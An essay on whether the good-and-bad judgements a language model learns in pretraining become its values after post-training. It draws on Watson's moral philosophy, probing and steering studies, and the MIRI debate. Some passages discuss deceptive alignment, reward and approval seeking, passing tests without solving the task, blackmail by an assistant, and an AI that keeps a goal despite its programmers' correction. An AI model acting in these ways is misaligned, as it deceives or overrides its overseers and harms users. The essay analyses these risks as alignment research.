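# Whether a Language Model's Pretrained Judgements of Good and Bad Are Its Values

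## Pretraining, post-training and the two candidate systems

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that produces text. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text and so acquires a great deal of information about the world, including what people call good and bad. During post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant that answers questions, carries out tasks and refuses some requests. It is not obvious how post-training affects the role of the information about good and bad. Post-training might connect it to behaviour so that the model comes to value what it judges good. Or the model might still only draw on it as it draws on its knowledge of chess openings, while habits from post-training determine its behaviour.

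### Predicting text

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the beginning of a document, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In symbols, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

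where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The result is a base model. It continues documents fluently, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question, and may well follow one question with another.

Although the formula has no term for good or bad, evaluations come in because people wrote the text, and what people write depends on what they approve of. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. Representing whether the author thinks David is behaving badly presumably also helps, since that affects what happens to him next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion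 Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, make the same point about feelings, noting that a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one.

In an early, small-scale example of this effect, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews one character at a time. The training used no labels for which reviews were favourable, but one of the network's 4,096 internal units came to track whether the text so far was favourable. A threshold on that unit sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. A reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so tracking it helps the network predict them.

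The unit tracked the reviewer's verdict, though, which need not be the network's own. The same applies to pretraining in general, because a large corpus contains both sermons and racist tracts, and a good predictor has to be able to continue either. Next-token prediction therefore rewards information about what a given writer would call good and what sort of writer is at work. Evaluative knowledge in this sense lets a model tell what people would call good or bad, whether or not the model acts on it.

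### Turning a predictor into an assistant

A base model can play the assistant to some extent even before post-training. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continued the pattern. Post-training instead builds this behaviour into the model's parameters.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each response given its request, using the same kind of objective as in pretraining. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage serves more to "elicit and format" the base model's existing abilities than to teach new ones.

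Preference training often follows. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, thousands of such comparisons go into training a separate reward model, which learns to predict the picks. The language model then generates answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The quantity to maximise is

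$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it widens the margin

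$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

so that the model comes to favour the chosen answer more strongly than it did before.

Rewards can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the product of preference tuning "taste", and adds that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. Some of a current model's motivation therefore comes from rewards that don't directly depend on anyone's opinion about good and bad.

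Pretraining takes much more time and data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and about 9 of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter version of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training data, under 1% of the pretraining total. The hypothesis in its title is the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly brings it out. However, the Olmo developers included instruction data and worked reasoning in a late stage of base-model training to prepare the model for post-training, so a base model's judgements may not come from ordinary human writing alone.

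In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how each stage of post-training changes the opinions a model expresses. They put 550 value-laden questions to models at many points during post-training and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. SFT changed the answers early and fast. When a small Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. The same base model shifted 15 points towards support when it was trained on a synthetic set of instructions instead. Preference training on standard data then usually changed little, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the chosen and rejected answers in those data taking much the same stance. When they built pairs that differed in stance, preference training did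 change the models' answers.

The methods also differ in what they can undo. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models towards the majority answers of one American party's supporters, then continued training on an evenly mixed set. A second round of SFT brought the answers back to balance, while DPO left most of the original lean in place. Both groups of researchers use "values" to mean the positions a model's answers take, but valuing something here means treating it as good in a way that guides what one does. A shift in expressed positions does not show what produces them.

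### Activations, probes and steering

Researchers study how a model produces its answers by looking at its activations. At each token position, each of the network's several dozen layers computes a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation at that position and layer. An activation can depend on earlier positions in the text but not on later ones, and the model produces the next token from the final layer's activation at the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a researcher can record, replace and restore every one of these activations, which nobody can do with a human judge. Researchers can treat each activation as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, one for each number in the list. Moving in a particular direction in that space sometimes corresponds to a change in some recognisable property, such as how favourable a review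 is.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to find such a direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to estimate a utility $\mu$ for each task, a score for how strongly the model favours it. They then fitted a linear probe, $\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the activation at the end of the task prompt and $w$ is the fitted direction. On tasks outside the training set, the predictions correlated with $\mu$ at 0.87.

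A number like that can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may have picked up the topic, if the model happens to favour, say, mathematics. Gilg and colleagues wanted an evaluative representation, one that encodes how favourable a thing is to the model in its context and not just what the thing is like (an ice cream as good, as opposed to cold). They therefore fitted a second probe to a separate program that encodes only the content of the text, and it predicted less well. Second, a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Laubrock found that probes could separate German texts by human authors from AI-generated ones, while the models' own answers to the same question did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Laubrock calls the step from what a model represents to what it answers the readout, and a probe alone does not test that step.

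Researchers can test the readout by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. In an early version, Radford and colleagues fixed their sentiment unit at a positive or a negative value, and the network wrote mostly glowing or mostly hostile reviews. Gilg and colleagues added their direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they increased the steering strength from negative to positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first of these tasks rose from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction can cause the model to choose one task over another, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it to choose when there is no steering. It also does not establish whether the direction represents a judgement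 of worth or only an inclination.

### Watson's two systems

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) is a standard philosophical treatment of the difference between a judgement of worth and a bare inclination. Watson wanted to explain how a person can act intentionally but not freely, as a kleptomaniac does. He proposes that what a person most values can differ from what they most strongly desire, because values and desires have different sources. An agent's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with factual beliefs, lead the agent to judge that a particular action is, on balance, the one to take. The motivational system is the set of considerations that move the agent to act. In a free agent, the valuational system largely determines the motivational system.

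One of Watson's examples is a person who grew up with the idea that nobody should ever divorce. This person now sees no justification for continuing their marriage but is still averse to divorce. If the aversion is stronger, the person stays, against their own judgement. They may still call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it, so someone can use the language of valuing and have the feelings that go with it even when, on Watson's account, the aversion is only a product of upbringing. Whether a desire expresses someone's values depends on where it comes from and what role it plays among their other ends. It doesn't depend on the desire's content, because two people can want the same thing, one out of judgement and the other out of habit.

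Watson treats the two systems as connected, because to value something is in part to want it. If a supposed evaluation never inclined a person to act in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being the person's evaluation at all. Hume held that we can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we already want, but not what to want. For Plato, on Watson's reading, to think a thing good is already to desire it. Watson agrees with Plato that valuing involves wanting, though in 1987 he qualified the claim that valuing something is the same as judging it good.

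### Four possible answers

A language model's pretrained evaluative knowledge is its candidate valuing system, because it can produce judgements about what would be good or best. The dispositions that post-training produces are its candidate desiring system, because they incline the model towards one answer or action over another.

Watson's distinction between valuing and motivation fits language models imperfectly. Watson's agent acts on many of their values, whereas a base model's judgements about fraud or kindness have so far affected only the text it goes on to produce. Trained dispositions have little in common with hunger and are closer to the learned aversion to divorce. This makes the two systems harder to tell apart, because a refusal that comes with the words "that would be wrong" could come from either. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to choices, so it finds whatever predicts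 choices, which in Watson's terms belongs primarily to motivation. A probe fitted to people's moral judgements would instead target the candidate for the valuing system. Whether the two probes would find the same direction is an empirical question.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, choose between pairs of activities, and its choices ranked helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings far below formatting data into tables. If the base model already held the information that people condemn such fraud, then on the linkage view, post-training connected this information to what the model does, and that connection made the judgement one of the model's values. On this view, the model disfavours the fraud because it judges the fraud bad.

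On the inert-knowledge view, the information still doesn't motivate the model. The model can use it to say that fraud is wrong or to write a convincing villain, but its motivation comes from a trained aversion to requests of this kind.

Someone might also deny that the model has any valuing system beyond its trained dispositions. On this view, the disposition against helping with fraud would be all the valuing there is, whether or not a judgement lay behind it. Watson wrote against a view of this type, and cites the philosopher R. B. Perry, who held that any object of interest has value because it is one.

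The remaining answer attributes any values to a persona, a character that the model produces, rather than to the network. The default persona is the helpful assistant. On this view, if anything here values honesty towards the elderly, it is that character. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute values to a language model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the characters in its text. The persona answer addresses who would hold the values but not how, so it is compatible with the linkage view.

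## The claim that post-training only connects existing judgement to behaviour

The linkage view is partly a response to a worry, older than language models, that a machine could know exactly what people want and not care. If so, a pretrained model's knowledge of good and bad would be no reason to expect it to behave well.

### Knowing without caring

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is inside a burning building. Since the device doesn't understand English, the user specifies the outcome as a large distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem, because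 the user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and so on. Yudkowsky argues that a description of everything a person would judge better or worse is finite but long, and that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole description.

Some readers took this as a prediction that AI would struggle to understand human values. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects that reading because the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and understands nothing. The length of the description matters because it measures how much has to get into a system's goals, and a system could know all of it without having any of it in its goals.

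Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, summed up the point about knowledge in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He was replying to people who thought that an AI too confused to see what its makers meant would also be too confused to do much harm. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligent system would understand what its makers meant. But its actions would still follow from the goal they wrote into an early and much less capable version, and that goal might not give the system any reason to correct their mistake. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes a similar view to Yudkowsky, using the example of an AI with the goal of making humans happy. The AI puts everyone on a dopamine drip. It hears their protests and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but carries on.

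In this picture, programmers write the goal first and the machine learns about human values later. A language model has already learned about human values when developers start shaping its behaviour, so they can direct it towards what it has learned. This is the main reason to think the older worry might not carry over to language models.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He distinguished between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. An AI understands human values if it has an accurate internal model of them, even if it lies about them or says nothing. To specify human values, developers need a function they can query that gives the value of any outcome. They could in principle give this function to another system to maximise. An AI cares about human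 values if it acts to bring about outcomes that such a function ranks highly.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected understanding to be hard. He argued that people at MIRI had treated specification as a serious difficulty in its own right, largely because human value is so complex, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving it as a by-product of learning from text. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get, in plain words, roughly the verdict an ordinary person would give. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. He was unsure how hard it is to make an AI care, and thought nobody had strong evidence on this.

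Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the original argument. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into a system's preferences, which is a different task from getting them into its predictions. Complexity matters, on his account, because the methods for shaping preferences are already unreliable, and it is harder to use them to get in a long and intricate description than a single bit. Barnett answered, in effect, that the description is now short, because a line of code that queries GPT about what is good takes up very few bits.

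Bensinger thought that this was a reason for optimism only if someone could say how to use it. The discussion also included an analogy with a short program that dials a random number and asks whoever picks up what is good, which nobody would count as progress on making a superintelligent machine safe. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubted that GPT-4 had solved even the specification problem. He argued that knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is very different from picking out something that would still be good if a powerful system pursued it as far as it could. He also thought that choosing what to aim at was less than a fifth of the problem, and that getting a system to aim at anything in particular was much harder.

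I think Barnett's critics are right that none of this bears directly on caring.

 

Barnett himself said this. The telephone comparison is weaker, though, because a stranger on the phone lacks the context and is slower than the system asking the question. A language model's judgement is already inside the system and uses the same information as everything else the model does.

Another participant asked Yudkowsky why he thought that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and what evidence could distinguish the two. One answer was that an emulation of a whole human brain would clearly have preferences, but a language model's processing is too unlike a brain's to assume the same of it. That may be true, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a system that is neither a brain nor a lookup table has preferences of its own.

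### The linkage argument

If a pretrained model can already judge good and bad, post-training might only have to connect that judgement to the model's output. Proponents tend to make this argument in a sentence or two in online discussions. In full, it goes roughly as follows.

1. A pretrained model already represents what people value, along with related ideas such as deference and obedience.
2. Post-training rewards behaviour that people judge good, so connecting these representations to the output is a simple way to score well.
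3. Training favours simple solutions that score well.
4. No misaligned solution is both as simple and as successful in training.
5. Post-training will therefore connect the model's existing judgement to its behaviour.

The linkage view includes the further claim that a model with this connection values what it judges good. Someone could accept all five points without accepting this claim.

The first premise is the most secure, but it is less specific than it looks, because a pretrained model represents many people's conflicting values and something has to select among them. Yudkowsky also objected that the goals one would most want in a very powerful system, such as accepting correction or having little impact on the world, are not ordinary human values, so the training text wouldn't contain them. One reply was that people do write about these ideas, and that "keep doing what these people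 say" is already close to accepting correction. The objection matters less for an assistant that mostly has to be honest and refuse to help with fraud.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* illustrates the second premise with the occultist Aleister Crowley, who wanted to stop using the word "I" and cut himself with a razor whenever he said it. He soon became very good at avoiding the word. The method worked because he could already tell whether he had said it. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 model could already read a set of rules and tell whether an answer complied, so training only had to bring its behaviour into line with them.

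However, the example also supports the inert-knowledge view. Crowley used his judgement to decide when to use the razor, but he may later have avoided saying "I" out of fear of the razor or out of habit, rather than because he believed the word was bad. A model's judgement could likewise supply the training signal without motivating the model's behaviour afterwards.

### Whether a short pointer is enough

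Barnett's point about short descriptions has a standard mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(V)$ of a set of values $V$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Yudkowsky's claim about wishes is that $K(V)$ is large for human values. For a pretrained model, the relevant quantity is $K(V \mid W)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $V$ given everything the model has already learned, $W$. If $W$ contains a good representation of human values, the program only has to locate it and can be very short. Such a program is called a pointer. Researchers can try to measure how small a change post-training makes, but a small change would not show whether the model cares about those values.

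A system can use the same pointer to its judgements of good and bad in different ways. When a base model writes a convincing villain, it has to locate its information about what people condemn, and it uses this information to decide what the villain does next. The pointer is just as short as it would be in a model that avoided those acts. The judgement guides what a model does if the model compares possible actions by how good it judges them, and tends to take the better one because of that comparison. Whether such guidance is enough for valuing depends on one's account of valuing, but a pointer without it would not be enough on any account that ties valuing to action.

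A human parallel makes the linkage view more plausible. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and that low-level reward then helps to connect these concepts to behaviour. The paper is openly speculative and says that many of its details are almost certainly wrong. But if something like this is true, people come to value things in much the same way as the linkage view says models do.

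Watson's example of the aversion to divorce is a problem for this parallel. Upbringing had connected that concept to behaviour too, yet the aversion outlasted the judgement, and Watson doesn't count it as a value. This suggests checking whether a model's behaviour changes when its judgement does. If it does, the judgement still influences the behaviour; otherwise, training may have used the judgement once to form a habit that no longer depends on it.

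The pointer may also pick out what people call good, since that is what a model learns from text, and this can differ from what is good or from what people would want on reflection. The difference may hardly matter when an assistant answers an everyday question, but it matters more when a system searches a huge number of plans for the one that its representation ranks highest, because such a search tends to find plans on which the representation is wrong. One participant in the debate over Barnett's argument held that current models do care about our preferences, and that the real problem is to make powerful systems care robustly. On that view, the linkage argument could be right about today's models and still give little reason for confidence about later ones.

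### Shortcuts that score as well

A pretrained model also represents what raters will approve of. This is a different idea from what is good, and post-training could connect it to the output instead. Which of the two is favoured depends on how simple each one is and on how well each fits the training data. As a rough model, suppose that training picks the goal $g$ that minimises

$$K(g \mid W) - \sum_i \log_2 p_g(c_i),$$

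where $c_i$ is the answer that raters chose in comparison $i$, and $p_g(c_i)$ is the probability that a model with goal $g$ gives to that choice. Real training resembles this only loosely.

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, and that in 100 of them the raters chose a flattering answer over a better one. A model that aims at good answers gives each of these 100 choices a probability of 0.1, while a model that aims at approval gives each a probability of 0.9. Both models give the same probabilities for the rest. The first model therefore needs $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ more bits to encode each of the 100 choices, or about 317 more bits in total. Aiming at good answers would give a shorter overall description only if its pointer were more than 317 bits shorter, which seems unlikely, since both ideas are common in human writing. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small proportion of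 consistent errors can outweigh a difference in simplicity. Even if the raters made no errors, the data would fit both goals equally well.

Proponents usually defend the fourth premise by arguing that a misaligned model could score well only through deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals that its developers didn't intend, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argues that this is very unlikely. Deceptive alignment requires a long-term goal, and pretraining gives a model no reason to do worse on the current word for the sake of a later one. A slightly longer-term goal would only compete with immediate performance, so training should discourage it. Wheaton adds that a pretrained model has the concept of following instructions within ethical limits before it pursues any goals. Fine-tuning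 then only has to direct the model toward that concept. If the concept is slightly off, the model can't tell it apart from what the developers intended, and training on the resulting mistakes will tend to improve the concept.

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues the opposite, that deceptive alignment is the default outcome. A summary of his argument, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, explains that a model with the wrong goal would still have a reason to perform well, because training would modify it if it performed badly, and might change its goal. Good performance in training is therefore poor evidence about which goal a model has.

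Wheaton's point about timing weakens Hubinger's scenario somewhat, but it isn't enough to defend the fourth premise. A model that simply aims at approval, or one with a large collection of habits, needs no long-term plan and has nothing to hide during training. Wheaton sets aside models that aim directly at reward, and in a later discussion called them a much more plausible source of risk than deceptive alignment. So even if deceptive alignment is as unlikely as Wheaton thinks, other misaligned solutions could score as well as the connection that the linkage argument predicts.

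The word "only" in the claim is also doubtful, because pretraining seems to supply more than knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers increased the share of positive writing about AI in the pretraining data, then put the models through SFT and DPO. These models behaved better than models that had only the post-training. Making the change in just the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Both groups of models presumably knew equally well that people condemn deception, so the difference probably came from what they had learned about how AI systems behave. If so, the models already had a tendency to act one way or another before post-training began.

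### Whether knowledge and values are ever separate

The linkage argument assumes a gap between a model's judgement and its behaviour, which post-training closes. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that language models have such a gap. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

Heylighen begins with the number of options an intelligent system faces. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible sequences, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{2000}$ possible 500-word answers. No machine could list these and score each one against a separate goal, so something has to narrow them down first. Animals narrow their options by what matters for survival, and language models by the probabilities they learned from text. Those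 probabilities reflect the writers' values as well as their knowledge. After the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will very probably write that it is wrong. Asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production, it won't propose using human bodies as raw material, because that is not a plausible continuation. On this account, a model selects for what is correct and what is acceptable in a single step.

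Heylighen is right that a network needn't have one component for facts and another for values. But the conclusion depends on people mostly writing what their readers find morally acceptable. A plausible continuation of a villain's speech is villainous. So a base model can't separate its knowledge from the outlook of whoever seems to be writing, and that outlook changes with the text.

One of Heylighen's own examples also counts against the stronger conclusion. An assistant trying to help a user keep their job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with. Heylighen says developers can prevent this with guardrails, meaning training to reject unethical requests and actions. If a model's learned values already filtered out every unacceptable step, guardrails would be unnecessary here. A shared network also does not guarantee that a judgement reaches the output, as Laubrock's comparison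 of probes with answers showed.

Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and grants that models acquire these from people. He denies that they are inherent values, because a model has no body to maintain and no drive of its own. His account undermines one version of the inert-knowledge view, in which knowledge is a store that a separate motivational part consults, but it doesn't establish that a model values what it judges good.

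### Habits in place of a connection

Post-training might also produce many narrow habits. Developers could fine-tune almost any model to say that it is a nice chatbot and would never cause harm, and the model might learn only to produce those words in that setting. Some people who discuss alignment compare this to making a pupil write "I won't do it again" a hundred times. They contrast it with a religious upbringing, which shapes someone over many years and in most of what they do. They hypothesize that a model's motivations come mostly from whichever parts of training gave it its abilities. Training on ethics is a small part of the total, so on this view it would have little influence on a long and difficult task.

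The hypothesis is most convincing for training with automatic rewards. The second premise of the linkage argument is that post-training rewards what people judge good, but a test suite rewards code that passes. A model trained this way gains nothing by consulting its judgement of good and bad, and it may gain by ignoring that judgement if it can pass the tests without solving the problem. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many of the reasons to feel good about current language models have been weakening. This fits the concern that the linkage argument applies better to an assistant trained mainly on human preferences than to an agent trained mainly on tasks.

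Critics of the hypothesis point out that pretraining may give a model most of its abilities, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model already finds some of the time. In that case the hypothesis would favour values from pretraining. Skills from task training could also serve other motives, as a lawyer's skill at argument can serve whatever the lawyer cares about. And narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour well outside the cases it covered, which is hard to explain if it produces only narrow habits.

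The two accounts predict different behaviour in unfamiliar cases. If post-training has connected a model's judgement to its behaviour, the model should avoid a new kind of fraud as soon as it recognises that the act is wrong, even if nothing in post-training resembled it. If post-training has produced only habits, the model may describe the act as wrong and help with it anyway. A model could also avoid the fraud in conversation but help with it when working as an agent, or the reverse, because different kinds of training shaped its behaviour in each setting.

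## Choosing a standard for when a judgement counts as valuing

Suppose a post-trained model calls a new kind of fraud wrong and then helps with it. One observer might conclude that the model judges fraud bad but doesn't value honesty. Another might conclude that the model never judged the fraud bad and only produced the words. A third might think that the model does value honesty but that something stopped it from acting on that value this time. The three can agree on everything the model did and disagree only about what judging and valuing involve.

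Philosophers have long argued about when a judgement counts as valuing, but most of them wrote about people. Unless they discuss AI, applying their accounts to a base model or an assistant is an extrapolation they might not accept.

### Whether a judgement has to motivate

Michael Smith gives the example of someone who convinces a friend to contribute to a famine relief collection. If the collector then knocks and the friend gives nothing, this seems to need a special explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. It wouldn't need one if the friend had only come to believe that a donation would help the charity.

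Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, use Smith's example to introduce simple internalism, the view that anyone who judges that they ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. Externalists deny any necessary connection between the judgement and the motivation.

Elizabeth Anscombe describes a shopper who puts everything on a list into a cart, and a detective who follows the shopper and writes down whatever goes in. The two lists may contain the same words, but only the shopper's list determines what goes into the cart. On a common view, desires work like the shopper's list, beliefs work like the detective's, and every action requires a desire. An internalist who accepts this view has a reason to think that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs.

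A base model's evaluative knowledge looks like the detective's list. Pretraining corrects it when it leads to a wrong prediction about what a writer approves of, and the model uses it only to produce more text. An internalist of this kind would therefore deny that a base model makes moral judgements. On this view, post-training would have to turn information about other people's judgements into the model's own judgements, which is more than connecting an existing judgement to behaviour. An externalist can say the base model already judges fraud wrong, and ask only whether post-training makes it care.

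Faraci and McPherson restrict their discussion to judgements of the form "I ought to do this". Someone named Jane can think that Jane is tired without realising that she is Jane, and this thought needn't make her want to sit down. Similarly, a base model's information that fraud is wrong is not about what the model itself ought to do. The assistant does refer to itself as "I", but using the pronoun is not enough to make a judgement about oneself.

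### Amoralists, depression and brain damage

The usual objection to internalism is that there could be an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them. Plato's Thrasymachus, for instance, thinks justice is whatever serves the powerful, and he doesn't care what it demands. R. M. Hare's work suggests the reply that people sometimes use moral words in inverted commas, to report what others call just or wrong. If Thrasymachus is doing this, he isn't making a judgement about justice himself, so his indifference isn't evidence against internalism.

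The reply is controversial as an account of people, but it describes a base model rather well, since the model's output follows the verdicts of whoever is writing. If reporting other people's verdicts is not enough for moral judgement, this output does not show that a base model makes moral judgements. The same doubt applies when an assistant produces the sentence "that would be wrong", since post-training might have taught it only to report a different set of verdicts.

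Depression is a harder case for internalists. A deeply depressed person may sincerely think that they ought to visit a friend, yet feel no inclination to go. Internalists can answer that the motivation exists but is too weak to notice. Faraci and McPherson also discuss the possibility that depression masks the motivation. A vase in a padded box is still fragile, though the padding keeps it from breaking. A judgement might keep its power to motivate in the same way, while depression prevents any actual motivation. In that case simple internalism is false, but judgements could still be desire-like states.

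Because of masking, a single failure by a language model to act on a judgement proves little. An instruction to play a villain might stop a judgement from affecting the output, and the judgement might take effect again once the instruction is gone. But anyone who explains a failure this way has to be able to name conditions under which the judgement would affect behaviour, because otherwise no result could count against their explanation.

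Adina Roskies argued against a strong form of internalism using patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), these patients typically score high on tests of moral reasoning, so they arguably understand moral terms. But their low skin conductance responses to moral stimuli and their own reports indicate that they lack the motivation that would normally go with their judgements.

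The encyclopedia adds that the patients are counterexamples only if this description of their state of mind is correct. An internalist could object that skin conductance measures arousal, and someone could be weakly motivated without much arousal. An internalist could also object that the patients might be repeating moral views they learned before the injury and no longer hold, though this is less convincing if the tests require them to reason about unfamiliar dilemmas.

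A base model could also do well on a written test of moral reasoning without any tendency to act accordingly. If Roskies is right about the patients, this combination is possible in people, and nobody can dismiss the inert-knowledge view as incoherent. But the comparison doesn't establish that base models make moral judgements. The patients presumably learned words like "wrong" while those words still motivated them, and a base model didn't learn them that way.

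Ordinary usage doesn't settle the dispute either. Shaun Nichols told 26 students about John, a psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and 85% answered that John really understands that it is wrong. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) put the same question to 93 people online in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, and only 48% agreed. They also criticised the question, because John might have some slight motivation and because understanding that something is wrong may differ from believing it. They concluded from further studies with more detailed cases that most people have some kind of internalist conception of moral belief. So when a researcher writes that a model "knows" fraud is wrong, readers may agree that the model understands this without agreeing that it believes it.

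Many internalists defend a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal. This allows for people whose depression or brain damage leaves them unmoved by their moral judgements. The claim is hard to apply to language models because there is no accepted standard of psychological normality for them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), internalists and externalists both have to explain why motivation ordinarily follows changes in moral judgement. Someone who thinks they should keep a promise feels some motivation to keep it. If they become convinced that they should help a stranger instead, they usually lose that motivation and want to help. Researchers can look for this pattern in a model without first deciding whether internalism is true. But the pattern has more than one possible explanation. A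 person might follow their moral judgements because they want their neighbours to think well of them, and a model that aims at raters' approval might follow its judgements for a similar reason.

### Valuing as more than judging good

In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson admits that his 1975 paper "conflates valuing with judging good", even though judging good "has no invariable connection with motivation" (quoted in Kubala 2017, *Valuing and Believing Valuable*). A model's pretrained evaluative knowledge might still count as judging good. But on Watson's later view, even a model that sincerely judged honesty to be good might not value it.

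In an example Kubala takes from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without the emotional and practical investment that valuing them requires. This is not irrational. People have limited time and feeling, so they can value only some things, but they can judge any number of things valuable. A base model is an extreme case, because it has information about the merits of almost everything people have praised in writing but no apparent investment in any of it.

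Samuel Scheffler's account tries to describe what this investment consists of. He proposes four conditions for valuing something for its own sake:

1. believing that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. being prone to various emotions about it, depending on the context;
3. tending to experience these emotions as appropriate;
4. tending to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action.

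Someone who values going to the opera thinks it worthwhile, feels disappointed if bad weather cancels a performance, finds this disappointment fitting, and gives the opera some priority when making plans.

A base model meets the first condition at most. An assistant that refuses to help with a fraud comes closer to meeting the fourth, if it really refuses because of the harm to the victims. The conditions about emotion are the main difficulty. A model can have internal representations of emotion concepts, such as those Sofroniew and colleagues studied, but it isn't clear that this amounts to being prone to disappointment or guilt. Anyone who applies Scheffler's conditions strictly therefore has to leave the question open, even for a model whose judgement reliably guides its actions.

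Kubala accepts the last three conditions but argues that the first is unnecessary. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He finds these feelings appropriate but still says, when asked, that following football isn't worthwhile. Kubala thinks that Rafael values football without believing it valuable, as people value trashy television shows that they love but wouldn't defend.

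One objection is that Rafael must have an implicit belief that football is valuable. Kubala replies that the only evidence for this belief would be Rafael's feelings and behaviour, so these come first in the explanation. Another objection is that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament rather than football. Kubala suggests checking whether he keeps following matches after the tournament ends. If he does, he values football.

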